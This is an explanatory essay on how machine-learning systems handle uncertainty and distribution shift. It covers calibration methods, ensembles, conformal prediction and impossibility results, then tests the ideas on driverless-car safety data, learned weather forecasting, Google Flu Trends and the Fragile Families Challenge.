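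We should expect this, because engineers choose T once, using clean photographs. Suppose that on clean photographs, answers with scores of 4 and 0 are right 88% of the time, so T = 2 is correct. On blurred photographs, answers with the same scores might be right only 60% of the time. T would then have to be about 10, but the engineers could not learn that from the clean photographs.

Later tests found the same problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that on satellite images with heavy artificial cloud, temperature scaling barely changed one model's calibration error, which was 0.403 with scaling and 0.400 without it. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that under severe shifts, such corrections could make calibration worse.

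### Asking several networks

Another approach is a deep ensemble, a set of networks that engineers train separately on the same data, each from a different random starting point. The ensemble's probability for a label is the average of its members' probabilities. If five networks give "dog" probabilities of 95%, 90%, 85%, 40% and 30%, the ensemble gives it 68%, and the wide spread is a sign that the training data did not determine the answer.

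A Bayesian neural network applies the same idea more systematically. Instead of finding one good setting for the network's adjustable numbers, it starts with a prior distribution over all the possible settings and updates it with Bayes' rule. Writing w for a setting, its prediction is

P(label | photograph, data) = Σ P(label | photograph, w) × P(w | data)

where the sum, strictly an integral, runs over every setting. Nobody can calculate this exactly for a network with millions of adjustable numbers, so researchers approximate it. Variational methods store an average and a spread for each number, then sample from them. Dropout switches off random parts of one network, runs it many times and averages the answers.

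The table shows the calibration errors that Ovadia and colleagues measured on distorted photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and ImageNet, which has 1,000. A quarter of the distortions gave errors above the upper quartile. The last two columns show the approximate resources each method uses compared with a single network. In these columns, k is the number of networks or repeated runs.

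| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Calculation | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% | 1 | 1 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% | 1 | 1 |
| Dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% | k | 1 |
| Variational Bayesian network | 6.4% | 18.7% | – | – | k | 2 |
| Deep ensemble | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% | k | k |

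Ensembles did best overall. Their advantage did not come simply from size, because doubling the width of a single network did not improve its calibration under larger shifts. The researchers used ensembles of ten networks, but five gave most of the benefit. The variational method did best on shifted handwritten digits, but it was hard to train on larger problems and failed badly on the advertising data.

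Disagreement among networks is still an unreliable sign of novelty. Suppose all five members of the robot's ensemble have learned that a round shape at a certain height is a child's head. When the robot sees a balloon, each member gives "child" a 95% probability, and so does the ensemble. The members share training photographs, a list of labels and usually a design, so they can easily make the same mistake. Averaging cancels errors only when they differ, which was also the weakness of KataGo's search.

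An exact Bayesian calculation wouldn't remove this problem, because Bayes' rule can't add a label to the list. If all the settings that fit the training data classify the balloon as a child, their average will too. Some researchers therefore change what the network outputs. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) does this with credal sets.

Ovadia and colleagues trained networks to recognise ten classes of bacteria from their DNA, then tested them on a mixture that included sequences from 60 other classes. Any answer for a sequence from those other classes was bound to be wrong, so it should have come with low confidence. But even with the best method, an ensemble, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were correct. The exact figure depends on how many unfamiliar sequences were in the mixture.

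### What newer models changed

The 2019 tests mostly used artificial distortions and networks that are now old. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with more realistic shifts. For example, they tested breast-density models on mammograms from different scanners, and tissue classifiers on slides that laboratories had stained differently.

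The largest improvement came from foundation models, which are networks that developers first train on very broad data and then adapt to a particular task. They were much better calibrated under shift than networks trained only on the task. A further test indicated that the gain came from the earlier training rather than the models' size. Ensembles of three models also helped, and ensembles of adapted foundation models gave the best results overall.

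A method that needs less computation also helped single models. The researchers added photographs of textures to the held-out data they used for temperature scaling, about one for every ten ordinary examples. Calibration under shift improved on every dataset, even though the textures were unrelated to mammograms or any of the other tasks. This is probably because the textures raise T, which makes the model less confident on all inputs. That would also explain why calibration on familiar data often got worse.

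These results are good evidence that broader data and better engineering help, as the "no new theory" reading predicts. They also show how much of this work is trial and error. Adding textures improved single models but often harmed ensembles. A method designed for shifted data helped on some tasks, did little on many and made things worse on others. An engineer with a new task has useful advice, but no theorem that limits how wrong the resulting probabilities could be. The shifts also kept the same labels, so the tests did not include objects outside those labels, such as the balloon.

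### A guarantee from counting

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed conformal prediction from the late 1990s. It gives a range of answers wide enough to contain the truth with a chosen frequency. This guarantee holds even if the network's probabilities are wrong.

Suppose the robot's software predicts how long each delivery will take, and its owners want a range that contains the actual time for 90% of deliveries. They proceed as follows:

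1. Train the software on past deliveries, but hold back 99 others.
2. Predict the time of each held-out delivery, and record how many minutes each prediction was off by.
3. Sort the 99 errors and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new delivery, predict the time and add and subtract the threshold.

If the 90th smallest error is 6 minutes and the software predicts 20 minutes for the next delivery, the range is 14 to 26 minutes. With n held-out errors and a target of 1 − α, the range extends on each side of the prediction by the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here n is 99 and the target is 0.9, so the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90.

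The guarantee needs only one assumption, which is that the 99 old deliveries and the new one are exchangeable. This is the condition in de Finetti's theorem, that the probability of a sequence doesn't depend on its order. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy it. The proof takes four steps:

1. Imagine the new delivery's error in a single list with the 99 old ones. Exchangeability makes the new error equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, if there are no ties.
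2. If the new error is below the threshold, at most 89 old errors are smaller, so its rank is 90 or less.
3. If the new error is above the threshold, at least 90 old errors are smaller, so its rank is 91 or more.
4. The range therefore contains the true time exactly when the new error ranks in the first 90 of 100, which has a probability of 90%.

Ties can only raise that figure. The proof doesn't depend on how the software works, so the guarantee holds even for a terrible predictor, which will have large errors and wide ranges. For a classifier, the error can be defined as 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct label. If the threshold is 0.85, the prediction for a new photograph is the set of all labels with a probability of at least 15%.

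This new result follows from Kolmogorov's axioms, but until someone proved it, engineers had no such guarantee for an arbitrary predictor. The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because the 90% is an average over all deliveries. If nine in ten deliveries take place by day, the ranges could contain the true time for 95% of those and only 45% of the ones at night, and still reach 90% overall.

The first step of the proof fails when the data shift. Suppose snow doubles every error. The new error is no longer equally likely to have any rank, because it tends to be near the top of the list. A range of plus or minus 6 minutes now contains the true time only for deliveries whose error would have been 3 minutes or less without the snow. If 60% of the old errors were that small, only about 60% of the ranges will contain the true time.

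### Adjusting after each mistake

In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès of Stanford University proposed a way to keep the ranges honest when the data change. Their method replaces the fixed miss rate α with a working value, α<sub>t</sub>, and adjusts it after each delivery:

α<sub>t+1</sub> = α<sub>t</sub> + γ(α − miss<sub>t</sub>)

Here miss<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the range did not contain the true time and 0 if it did, and γ controls how quickly the working value changes. With a target of α = 0.10 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working value by 0.009, which makes the next range wider or leaves it the same. A success raises it by 0.001. The adjustments balance when there are nine successes for every miss.

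The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the adjustments over T deliveries:

average miss rate − α = (α<sub>1</sub> − α<sub>T+1</sub>) / (γT)

The working value can't drift far below 0 or above 1. Below 0, the method gives an unlimited range, which can't miss, so the value rises again. Above 1, it gives an empty range, which always misses, so the value falls. The top of the fraction therefore stays small while the bottom grows. If the working value starts at 0.10, the average miss rate must be within about 9 percentage points of the target after 1,000 deliveries, and within 1 point after 10,000.

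This holds for any sequence of events, even one that an enemy chooses, and like the results on regret in poker, it requires no assumption about probability. But it guarantees little about any particular delivery. A method that gave an unlimited range nine times and an empty one the tenth time would have a miss rate of exactly 10% and be useless. The method also needs the true time after each delivery, so it can correct for a mistake only after making it. When the snow arrives, lowering the working value from 0.10 to 0.02 takes at least nine misses. That is acceptable when a miss means a late parcel, but not when it means that the robot hits a child.

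### Why some assumption is necessary

No method can work under every possible shift, as a short argument shows. Suppose the robot must label each object "stop" or "pass", and all its labelled photographs show the street by day while all the new ones show it at night. Now imagine two worlds that are identical by day but have opposite correct labels at night.

The training data are the same in both worlds, so the robot gives the same answers in both. Each answer that is right in one world is wrong in the other, so the robot's error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%, and in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time. More daytime photographs or unlabelled night-time ones don't help, because they are also the same in both worlds. If the robot chooses at random, the argument applies to its average error rate.

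One of the worlds may be absurd, but ruling it out requires an assumption about how day and night are related. In 2010, Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved stronger results of this kind, including that learning can fail even when the old and new inputs are similar and each input keeps its label, if no classifier under consideration does well on both the old and new data.

The problem can be solved under stronger assumptions. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) gives two standard conditions for correcting a change in the inputs. The chance of each label for a given input must stay the same, and the old data must cover every kind of input that appears in the new data. Engineers can then weight each old example by how common that kind of input is now, divided by how common it was before.

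In the earlier example of December deliveries, night photographs rise from 10% to 50% of the total. Each old night photograph therefore gets a weight of 5 and each daytime one a weight of 0.56, which gives the correct weighted error rate of 11%. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 that similar weights can repair conformal prediction. But if the old data contain no night photographs, the calculation divides by zero. Balloons fail the second condition in the same way. Causal models link old and new data differently, by assuming that some mechanisms stay fixed when others change.

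### When unlimited data are not enough

The two-worlds argument depends on the robot never seeing labelled examples from the night. *Adversarial Dynamical Systems Reveal Limits and Rules for Trustworthy Data-Driven Learning*, by Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko, identifies limits that apply even when the rules never change and the data never run out. The paper appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2026 under a slightly different title.

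They studied dynamical systems, in which a fixed rule F turns each state into the next: x<sub>n+1</sub> = F(x<sub>n</sub>). The learner doesn't know F but sees pairs of successive states. It tries to find patterns by using the Koopman operator K, which takes any measurement g of the state and gives its value one step later:

[Kg](x) = g(F(x))

This helps because a complicated rule may have a simple effect on the right measurement. Suppose F squares a positive number. The rule isn't linear, but the logarithm of the number doubles at every step, since log x² = 2 log x. The factor 2 is an eigenvalue of K. Eigenvalues describe how a system grows, decays or oscillates. The learner's task is to find a kind of spectrum, which contains all the eigenvalues and any other factor for which some measurements come as close as we like to being multiplied by it at each step.

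Colbrook and colleagues proved that no method can do this reliably for some ordinary-looking families of systems. One family consists of continuous, reversible rules on a disk that preserve area, and another of smooth, reversible rules on the numbers from 0 to 1. For any method that updates its estimates as it gets more data, each family contains a system on which the estimates fail to converge to the right answer. If the method uses randomness, its chance of success on some system is at most 50%. These results apply to every kind of computer, including a hypothetical one that calculates with perfect precision.

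The proofs work by constructing systems that fit the data seen so far but make the method fail later. This is possible because long-run averages may settle arbitrarily slowly, so no universal rule can determine when a learner has enough data, and because the designer of the system can make temporary behaviour look permanent for as long as they like.

The theorems concern the spectrum, and a learner that can't find it may still predict the next few steps well. This is a narrower result than the University of Cambridge announced, which was that AI can't solve some problems "no matter how much data it's given". A method could in principle find even the spectrum by taking three limits one after another. It would first collect unlimited pairs of states for a fixed set of measurements, then enlarge the set without limit, and finally reduce its tolerance for error to zero. No engineer can finish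 even the first step, and there is no general rule for when to move on to the next.

The suggestion that the results may help explain why chatbots invent facts is also speculative, since the proofs concern mathematical systems, not language models.

The more useful part of the paper gives conditions under which learning works. If the system preserves volume, and the learner knows a limit on how far apart two nearby states can move in one step, then a single sequence of estimates converges and comes with error bounds. Such a limit always exists for these systems, but a learner that doesn't know it can fail even with the same data.

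Colbrook and colleagues used their error bounds to discard unreliable patterns in satellite records of Arctic sea ice from 1979 to 2021. They then forecast which areas would be open water from 2012 to 2020. For forecasts more than a month ahead, their method was more accurate than IceNet, a deep learning model, and SEAS5, a leading physical model. Their method trained on a laptop in under a second, while IceNet needs more than a day on a graphics processor. One forecasting task isn't enough to show that theory generally helps more than scale. But here a theorem about what goes wrong led fairly directly to a more accurate program that trains faster, without any change to the axioms of probability.

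### Why the limits apply to people and future theories

People handle unfamiliar situations fairly well, but the two-worlds argument rules out one version of the idea that they do so by using some principle that machines lack. The argument uses only the fact that the same data lead to the same answer, or to the same odds of each answer, whether the answer comes from a neural network, a person or a mathematician with a new theory of probability.

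A passer-by recognises the balloon because she has seen balloons at parties, and she expects solid objects to stay solid after dark from a lifetime's experience and whatever evolution built into her brain. In terms of the theorem, she has more data and better assumptions than the robot. If she had only its daytime photographs and no expectations about night, she could not do better than the robot in both worlds.

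A theory with new axioms might still be useful. It could describe a learner that treats both worlds as possible without choosing between them, which would represent the uncertainty better than 98% confidence in one. But this wouldn't reveal which world the robot is in, and at some point the robot has to stop or drive on. No set of axioms can provide accurate predictions under arbitrary shift, and more data won't solve the problem either if they all come from the old conditions.

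Real shifts are rarely as bad as the ones in the proofs, and engineers can test some of the assumptions they rely on. They can compare new photographs with old ones, without any labels, to see whether the old data cover the new. But to check whether the labels have changed, someone has to label some of the new night photographs.

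## Driving, weather and world events: tests outside games

The proofs about distribution shift show that a learning system can fail when conditions change, but not how often real systems fail or why. Results from driving, weather forecasting and the prediction of human affairs help answer both questions. If a second method does better with the same data, the first method caused some of its own error. If a method improves when given more data, some of its error came from missing data. Chance is harder to identify as a cause, because researchers can infer it only when better methods and more data have both stopped helping.

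### Forecasts about driverless cars

In 2016, the year AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, several company leaders predicted when driverless cars would arrive. Piekniewski expected the cars to fail when they met surprises on the road.

| Forecast in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Elon Musk: a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip |
| Ford: a robotaxi without a steering wheel would be in large-scale service in 2021 | Argo AI, Ford's self-driving venture, closed in 2022 |
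| John Zimmer, Lyft's co-founder: self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021 |
| Piekniewski: self-driving cars would end the excitement about AI | Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several US cities |

The company leaders were wrong about the dates, and Piekniewski underestimated what engineers could do about surprises. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Waymo says that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around five US cities.

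These cars still can't drive everywhere. The industry classes them as Level 4, which means they need no human driver within specified places and conditions. Level 5 cars, which could drive in all conditions, do not yet exist, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's research summary *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

### The 275-million-mile calculation

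Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove that they were as safe as human drivers. Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Suppose a driverless car has exactly that death rate, so that p, the chance of a death in any one mile, is 0.0000000109. Its chance of completing n miles without a death is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To show with 95% confidence that the car is no worse than this, the distance must be long enough to reduce that chance to 5%:

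(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

n = log 0.05 / log(1 − p) ≈ 3.0 / p ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover this distance, roughly 275 million miles. Fortune (2016) quoted Paddock as saying that the most any developer had logged was about 1.3 million miles. A car with the same death rate per mile as human drivers would have a 98.6% chance of driving 1.3 million miles without a death, so a record of no deaths over that distance was almost no evidence that a car was safer than a human driver.

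It is harder to measure how safe a car is than to show that it is no worse than a human driver. To estimate its death rate to within 20%, researchers need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

Waymo's total is now very close to 275 million miles, but it doesn't meet the condition, because people have died in crashes involving its cars. According to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*, the first fatal crash involving a fully driverless vehicle happened in San Francisco on 19 January 2025. The Waymo car was empty and had stopped in traffic when a speeding driver hit it and several other vehicles. Deaths count in RAND's formula regardless of who is at fault. One death raises the distance needed from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and each further death raises it again.

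The formula also assumes that every mile carries the same independent risk, which is the i.i.d. assumption again. Driving doesn't satisfy it. Waymo changes its software every few months, so the miles from 2021 are partly evidence about different software. The human crash rate also varies by place. On surface streets, drivers in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston, according to *Waymo research* (Awan, 2026), a reprint of a company article. The national average is about three times Boston's rate, so proving safety there would take roughly three times as many miles.

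### Crashes compared with human drivers

Fatal crashes are still too rare for a direct comparison of driverless and human driving, so researchers count injuries and deployed airbags instead. The latest peer-reviewed comparison is *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo. They compared 127 million driverless miles with human driving in the four counties where Waymo did most of its business. They matched the miles by location, hour and day of the week, because taxis do a lot of late-night driving. Between midnight and 4 a.m. at weekends, human drivers crashed at 2.7 to 6.2 times their average rate.

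The company has an obvious interest in the result. The best independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a July preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that has not yet been peer reviewed. Companies had to report every crash, however minor, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the reports of 736 crashes and kept the 159 that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver.

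| | Scanlon and colleagues | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 127 million, to September 2025 | 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| Human baseline | Same counties, matched by place and time | Same urban areas, at all hours |
| Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer (77% to 88%) | 81% fewer (68% to 89%) |
| Other results | 86% fewer with an airbag deployed, 90% fewer with a serious or fatal injury | 68% fewer crashes that people would report to police (60% to 75%) |

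The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. The two groups used different data and definitions, so their close agreement on injuries is partly luck. Their estimates of the human baseline can differ widely. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. Waymo's figure includes an allowance for unreported crashes, but that explains only a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from geography, since Waymo adjusts its baseline towards the streets where its taxis drive most, while the institute used the whole urban area. The injury crash rate for Waymo's cars was 76% lower than the human rate in the institute's comparison and 90% lower in the company's.

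The institute's researchers raised other objections to their comparison. No driverless Waymo car used a freeway during the period. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. About half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can beat it without driving as well as a careful person. Some of the counts are very small. Three of Waymo's crashes involved cyclists, which is consistent with a rate anywhere from 62% lower than that of human drivers to nearly four times as high.

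None of these objections is large enough to explain a difference of about 80%, but the result applies to one company. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that the industry has no common standard for comparison.

Other drivers, rather than Waymo's software, make many of the remaining errors. Up to June 2026, Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the company's human baseline. They were in 88 rear-end crashes, compared with an expected 169. In the institute's smaller sample, another driver hit the Waymo in 13 of 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes. Better prediction might prevent some of these, for example by letting the car brake earlier and more gently, but it can't keep the drivers behind from being distracted.

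### Maps, limits and remote help

Waymo's engineers have reduced the number of surprises the car meets, as well as training it to deal with them. They prepare detailed maps of the lanes, kerbs and traffic lights in each service area, so the car can compare what its sensors detect with the map. Waymo also chooses which roads its cars use and can suspend the service in bad weather. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) consider the safety record limited evidence because the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads.

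When a Waymo car's software can't resolve a situation, it may send camera images to remote staff with a question, such as whether a lane is closed. A staff member answers or suggests a route, but the car still does the driving. The crash figures therefore measure the software, maps, operating rules and people together. The federal database doesn't separate remote advice from remote driving.

Remote help works as long as the cars don't all need it at once. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's software could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and the company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But some cars sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to go, and the sudden rush of requests caused delays that left cars waiting at intersections and blocking traffic. The company had planned for a dark traffic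 light, but it had staffed for requests that would arrive more or less independently.

### What the recall records show

US safety regulators require a company to file a recall report when it finds a safety defect, even if a software update can fix it. These reports are among the best records of what driverless cars get wrong.

| Company and date of recall | Situation | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
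| Cruise, November 2023 | Another car knocked a pedestrian into its path | Misread the collision as a side impact and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet |
| Waymo, February 2024 | A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards at an angle | Predicted the pickup's path wrongly and hit it, as did a second Waymo minutes later |
| Waymo, June 2024 | A utility pole stood at the edge of an alley with no kerb | Gave the pole too low a risk of damage and drove into it |
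| Waymo, May 2025 | Chains and gates hung across roads and entrances | Ran into them at low speed; the company counted 16 such collisions |
| Waymo, December 2025 | School buses had stopped with their lights flashing | Sometimes drove past them |

The second Waymo hit the same pickup because every car ran the same software. Human drivers make different mistakes, but a software fault repeats in any car in the fleet that meets the same situation. Sharing software also meant Waymo could fix how every car handles oddly towed vehicles without waiting for each car to encounter one.

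These cases differ in how surprising they were. Nobody is likely to anticipate a pickup that travels backwards at an angle to the truck towing it, but every designer knows about school buses, so the school bus error came from the method or its testing. Engineers fixed the towing error after two collisions, which suggests that the method could handle such a case once they had thought of it.

An earlier death shows a real gap in a system's list of possibilities. In 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classed her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because its designers had made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk.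 Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of her previous movements, so it couldn't work out that she was heading into the car's path. The human supervisor was looking away from the road. The missing category was easy to add afterwards, and ordinary probability would have been enough to use it, but the designers had no reliable way to notice the omission before the crash.

### Moving to another country

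A self-driving car taken to a new country faces different signs, lane rules and driving habits all at once. In January 2025, critics of current machine learning called it exceedingly ambitious to train a car in one country and expect it to drive in another. Several companies were already trying some version of this.

Tesla released its driver-assistance system for city streets in China in February 2025. China restricts the export of driving data, and Musk said that Tesla had trained the system partly on videos of Chinese roads from the internet. Drivers had to supervise it. They soon reported that it strayed into bus and bicycle lanes, and one said he got seven fines on a single trip. Chinese roads often have lanes that change use with the time of day, and the system's training data, which came mostly from North America, probably included few of them.

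The British company Wayve trained its driving system in the United Kingdom, where people drive on the left, and then took it to the United States. Wayve reported that after 500 hours of American driving, collected over eight weeks, the system performed as well there as it did in the United Kingdom. Wayve measured this itself, and a person sat behind the wheel ready to take over.

The Chinese company WeRide has gone further. In November 2025 it began charging for driverless rides in Abu Dhabi, though it had been running cars there with safety staff since 2021. Waymo was similarly gradual in Tokyo. Reuters reported in April 2025 that the company would start by having people drive its cars there to collect data.

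None of these companies put a car in a new country and had it drive unsupervised on its first day, as a tourist does with a hire car. If that was the critics' standard, they were right. However, the remaining error seems to come mainly from missing data, because Wayve's system improved quickly with a small amount of new data. A tourist also has the advantage of being able to read the local rules before setting off.

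### Many forecasts instead of one

Weather forecasting provides many more independent tests than driving, because forecasters can check every prediction within days. One known source of uncertainty is that small errors in the measurements of today's atmosphere grow until they spoil the forecast, which limits useful forecasts of daily weather to roughly two weeks. Weather services therefore run their computer models many times from slightly different starting conditions, producing a set of forecasts called an ensemble. If 15 out of 50 forecasts have rain in Paris on Thursday, the chance of rain is about 30%.

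The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs an ensemble called ENS, which many specialists considered the best in the world. A supercomputer produces each of its 50 forecasts by solving equations for air movement, heat and moisture. GenCast, which Ilan Price and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in December 2024, learned from 40 years of past weather and contains no such equations.

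GenCast is a diffusion model, the same type of system as many image generators. To train it, the researchers took the actual weather at some past time and added random noise to it. The network had to recover the original from the noisy version and the weather 12 and 24 hours earlier. After training, it makes a new forecast in these steps:

1. Take the weather now and 12 hours ago.
2. Start from pure random noise covering the whole globe.
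3. Have the network remove a little of the noise, guided by the two known weather maps, and repeat until a complete map for 12 hours ahead remains.
4. Treat that map as the current weather and go back to the second step, until the forecast reaches 15 days.

Different noise gives a different forecast, so the researchers could produce as many as they liked. Each 15-day forecast took about eight minutes on one of Google's specialised processors. Earlier machine-learning models were trained to minimise their average error. If a storm might pass either north or south of a city, the forecast with the lowest average error is a blurred, weak storm over both routes. GenCast instead predicts a sharp storm on one route in some of its forecasts and on the other in the rest.

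### Scoring an ensemble

To compare ensembles, Price and colleagues used the continuous ranked probability score. For one place and time, it is

score = average distance from the forecasts to the outcome − half the average distance between the forecasts

The second average includes each forecast's distance from itself, which is zero. Lower scores are better. The first part penalises inaccuracy, and the second gives credit for spread, so an ensemble's score doesn't suffer too much when its forecasts differ. The score is the Brier score for "the temperature will be below x", added up over every possible x.

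Suppose one ensemble forecasts temperatures of 18, 20 and 22 degrees, while another gives 20 degrees three times.

| Actual temperature | Score for 18, 20, 22 | Score for 20, 20, 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 degrees | 0.44 | 0 |
| 21 degrees | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 24 degrees | 3.11 | 4.00 |

If the temperature is 21 degrees, the first ensemble's average distance from the outcome is (3 + 1 + 1)/3, or 1.67. Subtracting half the average distance between its forecasts, 0.89, gives a score of 0.78. The second ensemble scores better only if the temperature is within about two-thirds of a degree of its forecast. As with the Brier score, a forecaster does best on average by being honest, which here means giving the spread she actually expects.

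The researchers compared GenCast and ENS on 1,320 combinations of weather variable, altitude and lead time, using data from all of 2019, a year GenCast hadn't trained on. GenCast scored better on 97.2% of them, and on 99.8% of those with lead times over 36 hours. It was also better at forecasting extreme heat, extreme wind and the tracks of tropical cyclones. The spread of its forecasts matched its actual errors well, so its better scores didn't come simply from making narrower forecasts.

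A learned model did better than ENS at the same task, so some of the error in ENS came from its method. GenCast's remaining error comes from its own faults, gaps in the measurements and the growth of small errors, which no method can wholly prevent. The result is strong evidence that ordinary machine learning can produce good probabilities outside games. But GenCast still relies on physics. Its training data came from a physical model that combined past measurements into complete maps, and it needs the same kind of map to start each forecast. The European centre has run its own learned ensemble alongside the physical one since July 2025.

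### Storms stronger than any in training

A high average score is weak evidence of how well a model handles events missing from its training data. Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this directly in a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They used FourCastNet, an earlier learned weather model that makes single forecasts. Forecasters rank tropical cyclones from Category 1 to Category 5, which starts at sustained winds of 157 miles an hour. The researchers trained one version of the model on all the weather from 1979 to 2015, and another on the same data with every cyclone of Category 3 or above removed. They then tested both versions on real Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

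The two versions forecast the world's weather about equally well overall, but the version trained without strong storms couldn't forecast Category 5 cyclones. It kept predicting that they would reach only about Category 2, near the upper limit of its training data. This error is dangerous because people might not evacuate for a Category 2 storm. A developer who looked only at the usual test scores wouldn't have noticed any difference between the two versions.

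The researchers also trained versions of the model on data that left out strong storms in only one region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These versions did have some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms in that region, even though they had trained only on weaker ones there. This surprised the researchers, because the model's input includes location, so it could easily have learned separate patterns for each ocean. It had apparently learned something about strong cyclones that applies in both.

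The experiment distinguishes two kinds of unfamiliar storm. A Category 5 storm in the Atlantic was a new combination for the model, but it had trained on strong storms elsewhere and on the Atlantic. When all strong storms were removed from the training data, the model had to go beyond the range of that data, and it failed. KataGo is similar in one respect, since its average strength also hid a failure on positions that were rare in training.

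More data would fix this error, because the storms missing from the training data are on record. A physical model can also avoid it without training on any storm, since its equations apply to strong winds as well as weak ones. In terms of the two-worlds argument, those equations supply the assumption linking familiar weather to unfamiliar weather. For a storm stronger than any on record, more historical data can't help, so the choice of method matters. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that the European centre's physical model was still more accurate than several leading learned models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The learned models tended to underestimate by how much the records would be broken.

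### Google Flu Trends and the latest observation

Google Flu Trends was an early attempt to predict human behaviour from a very large dataset. US health authorities publish the percentage of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, but the figures arrive a week or two late. In 2008, Google began to estimate the current percentage from people's searches. Its engineers tested 50 million search terms against 1,152 official figures and kept the 45 that fitted best.

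Google Flu Trends had so many search terms to choose from, and so few flu figures to match them against, that some matches were bound to be coincidences. The engineers had to remove searches about high school basketball, which matched only because basketball and flu both peak in winter. In spring 2009, swine flu arrived out of season and the system badly underestimated it. Google revised the formula, but David Lazer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2014 that it had then overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

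In a 2022 paper, Gigerenzer, Konstantinos Katsikopoulos, Özgür Şimşek and Marcus Buckmann compared the system with a rule that uses only the latest official percentage available and predicts that this week's will be the same. Over about eight years, Google's average error was 0.38 percentage points and the rule's was 0.20.

The rule works because flu usually changes slowly from week to week. After a surprise, the rule recovers as soon as the next figure comes out. Google's formula didn't correct itself this way, so its mistakes continued from week to week, even though the official figures that revealed them were freely available. But the rule can never predict a turning point, so it can't help a hospital that wants to know whether cases will peak in a month.

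The two methods used different information, so their comparison supports simplicity in an unstable world less clearly than Gigerenzer suggests. Lazer's group found that combining the search data with the delayed official figures did better than either alone. If that is right, leaving out the most useful data was a bigger problem than complexity. The error in 2009 came partly from data that covered only ordinary winters, but most of the later error came from the method. Google probably made the errors worse by changing its search engine to suggest health-related searches, which altered the behaviour the system was measuring.

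### Predicting how lives turn out

The Fragile Families Challenge tested whether better methods could make better predictions from the same data. Sociologists had followed several thousand American families, most of them with unmarried parents, since the birth of a child around 2000. In 2017, Matthew Salganik and colleagues at Princeton University invited researchers to predict what had happened to each family by the time the child was 15. They published the results in 2020.

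The data covered 4,242 families and included 12,942 variables about each one, from the child's birth to the age of 9. The organisers released the outcomes at 15 for half the families and kept the rest back for testing. In all, 160 teams submitted predictions. They measured accuracy with

R² = 1 − (sum of the squared errors) / (sum of the squared errors from predicting the average for everyone)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and a prediction that is no better than the average scores 0.

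| Outcome at age 15 | Best R², approximately |
|---|---|
| Material hardship in the household | 0.2 |
| The child's school grades | 0.2 |
| The child's perseverance, or "grit" | 0.05 |
| Eviction | 0.05 |
| Loss of a job by the main carer | 0.05 |
| Job training for the main carer | 0.05 |

Even 0.2 is low, because it leaves 80% of the squared error. The typical error is then only about 11% smaller than if the researchers had predicted the average for everyone (the square root of 0.8 is about 0.89). The organisers also tried a simple statistical model with four variables. Three described the mother, and the fourth was usually the same outcome at age 9. The best teams, using thousands of variables and modern machine learning, did only slightly better.

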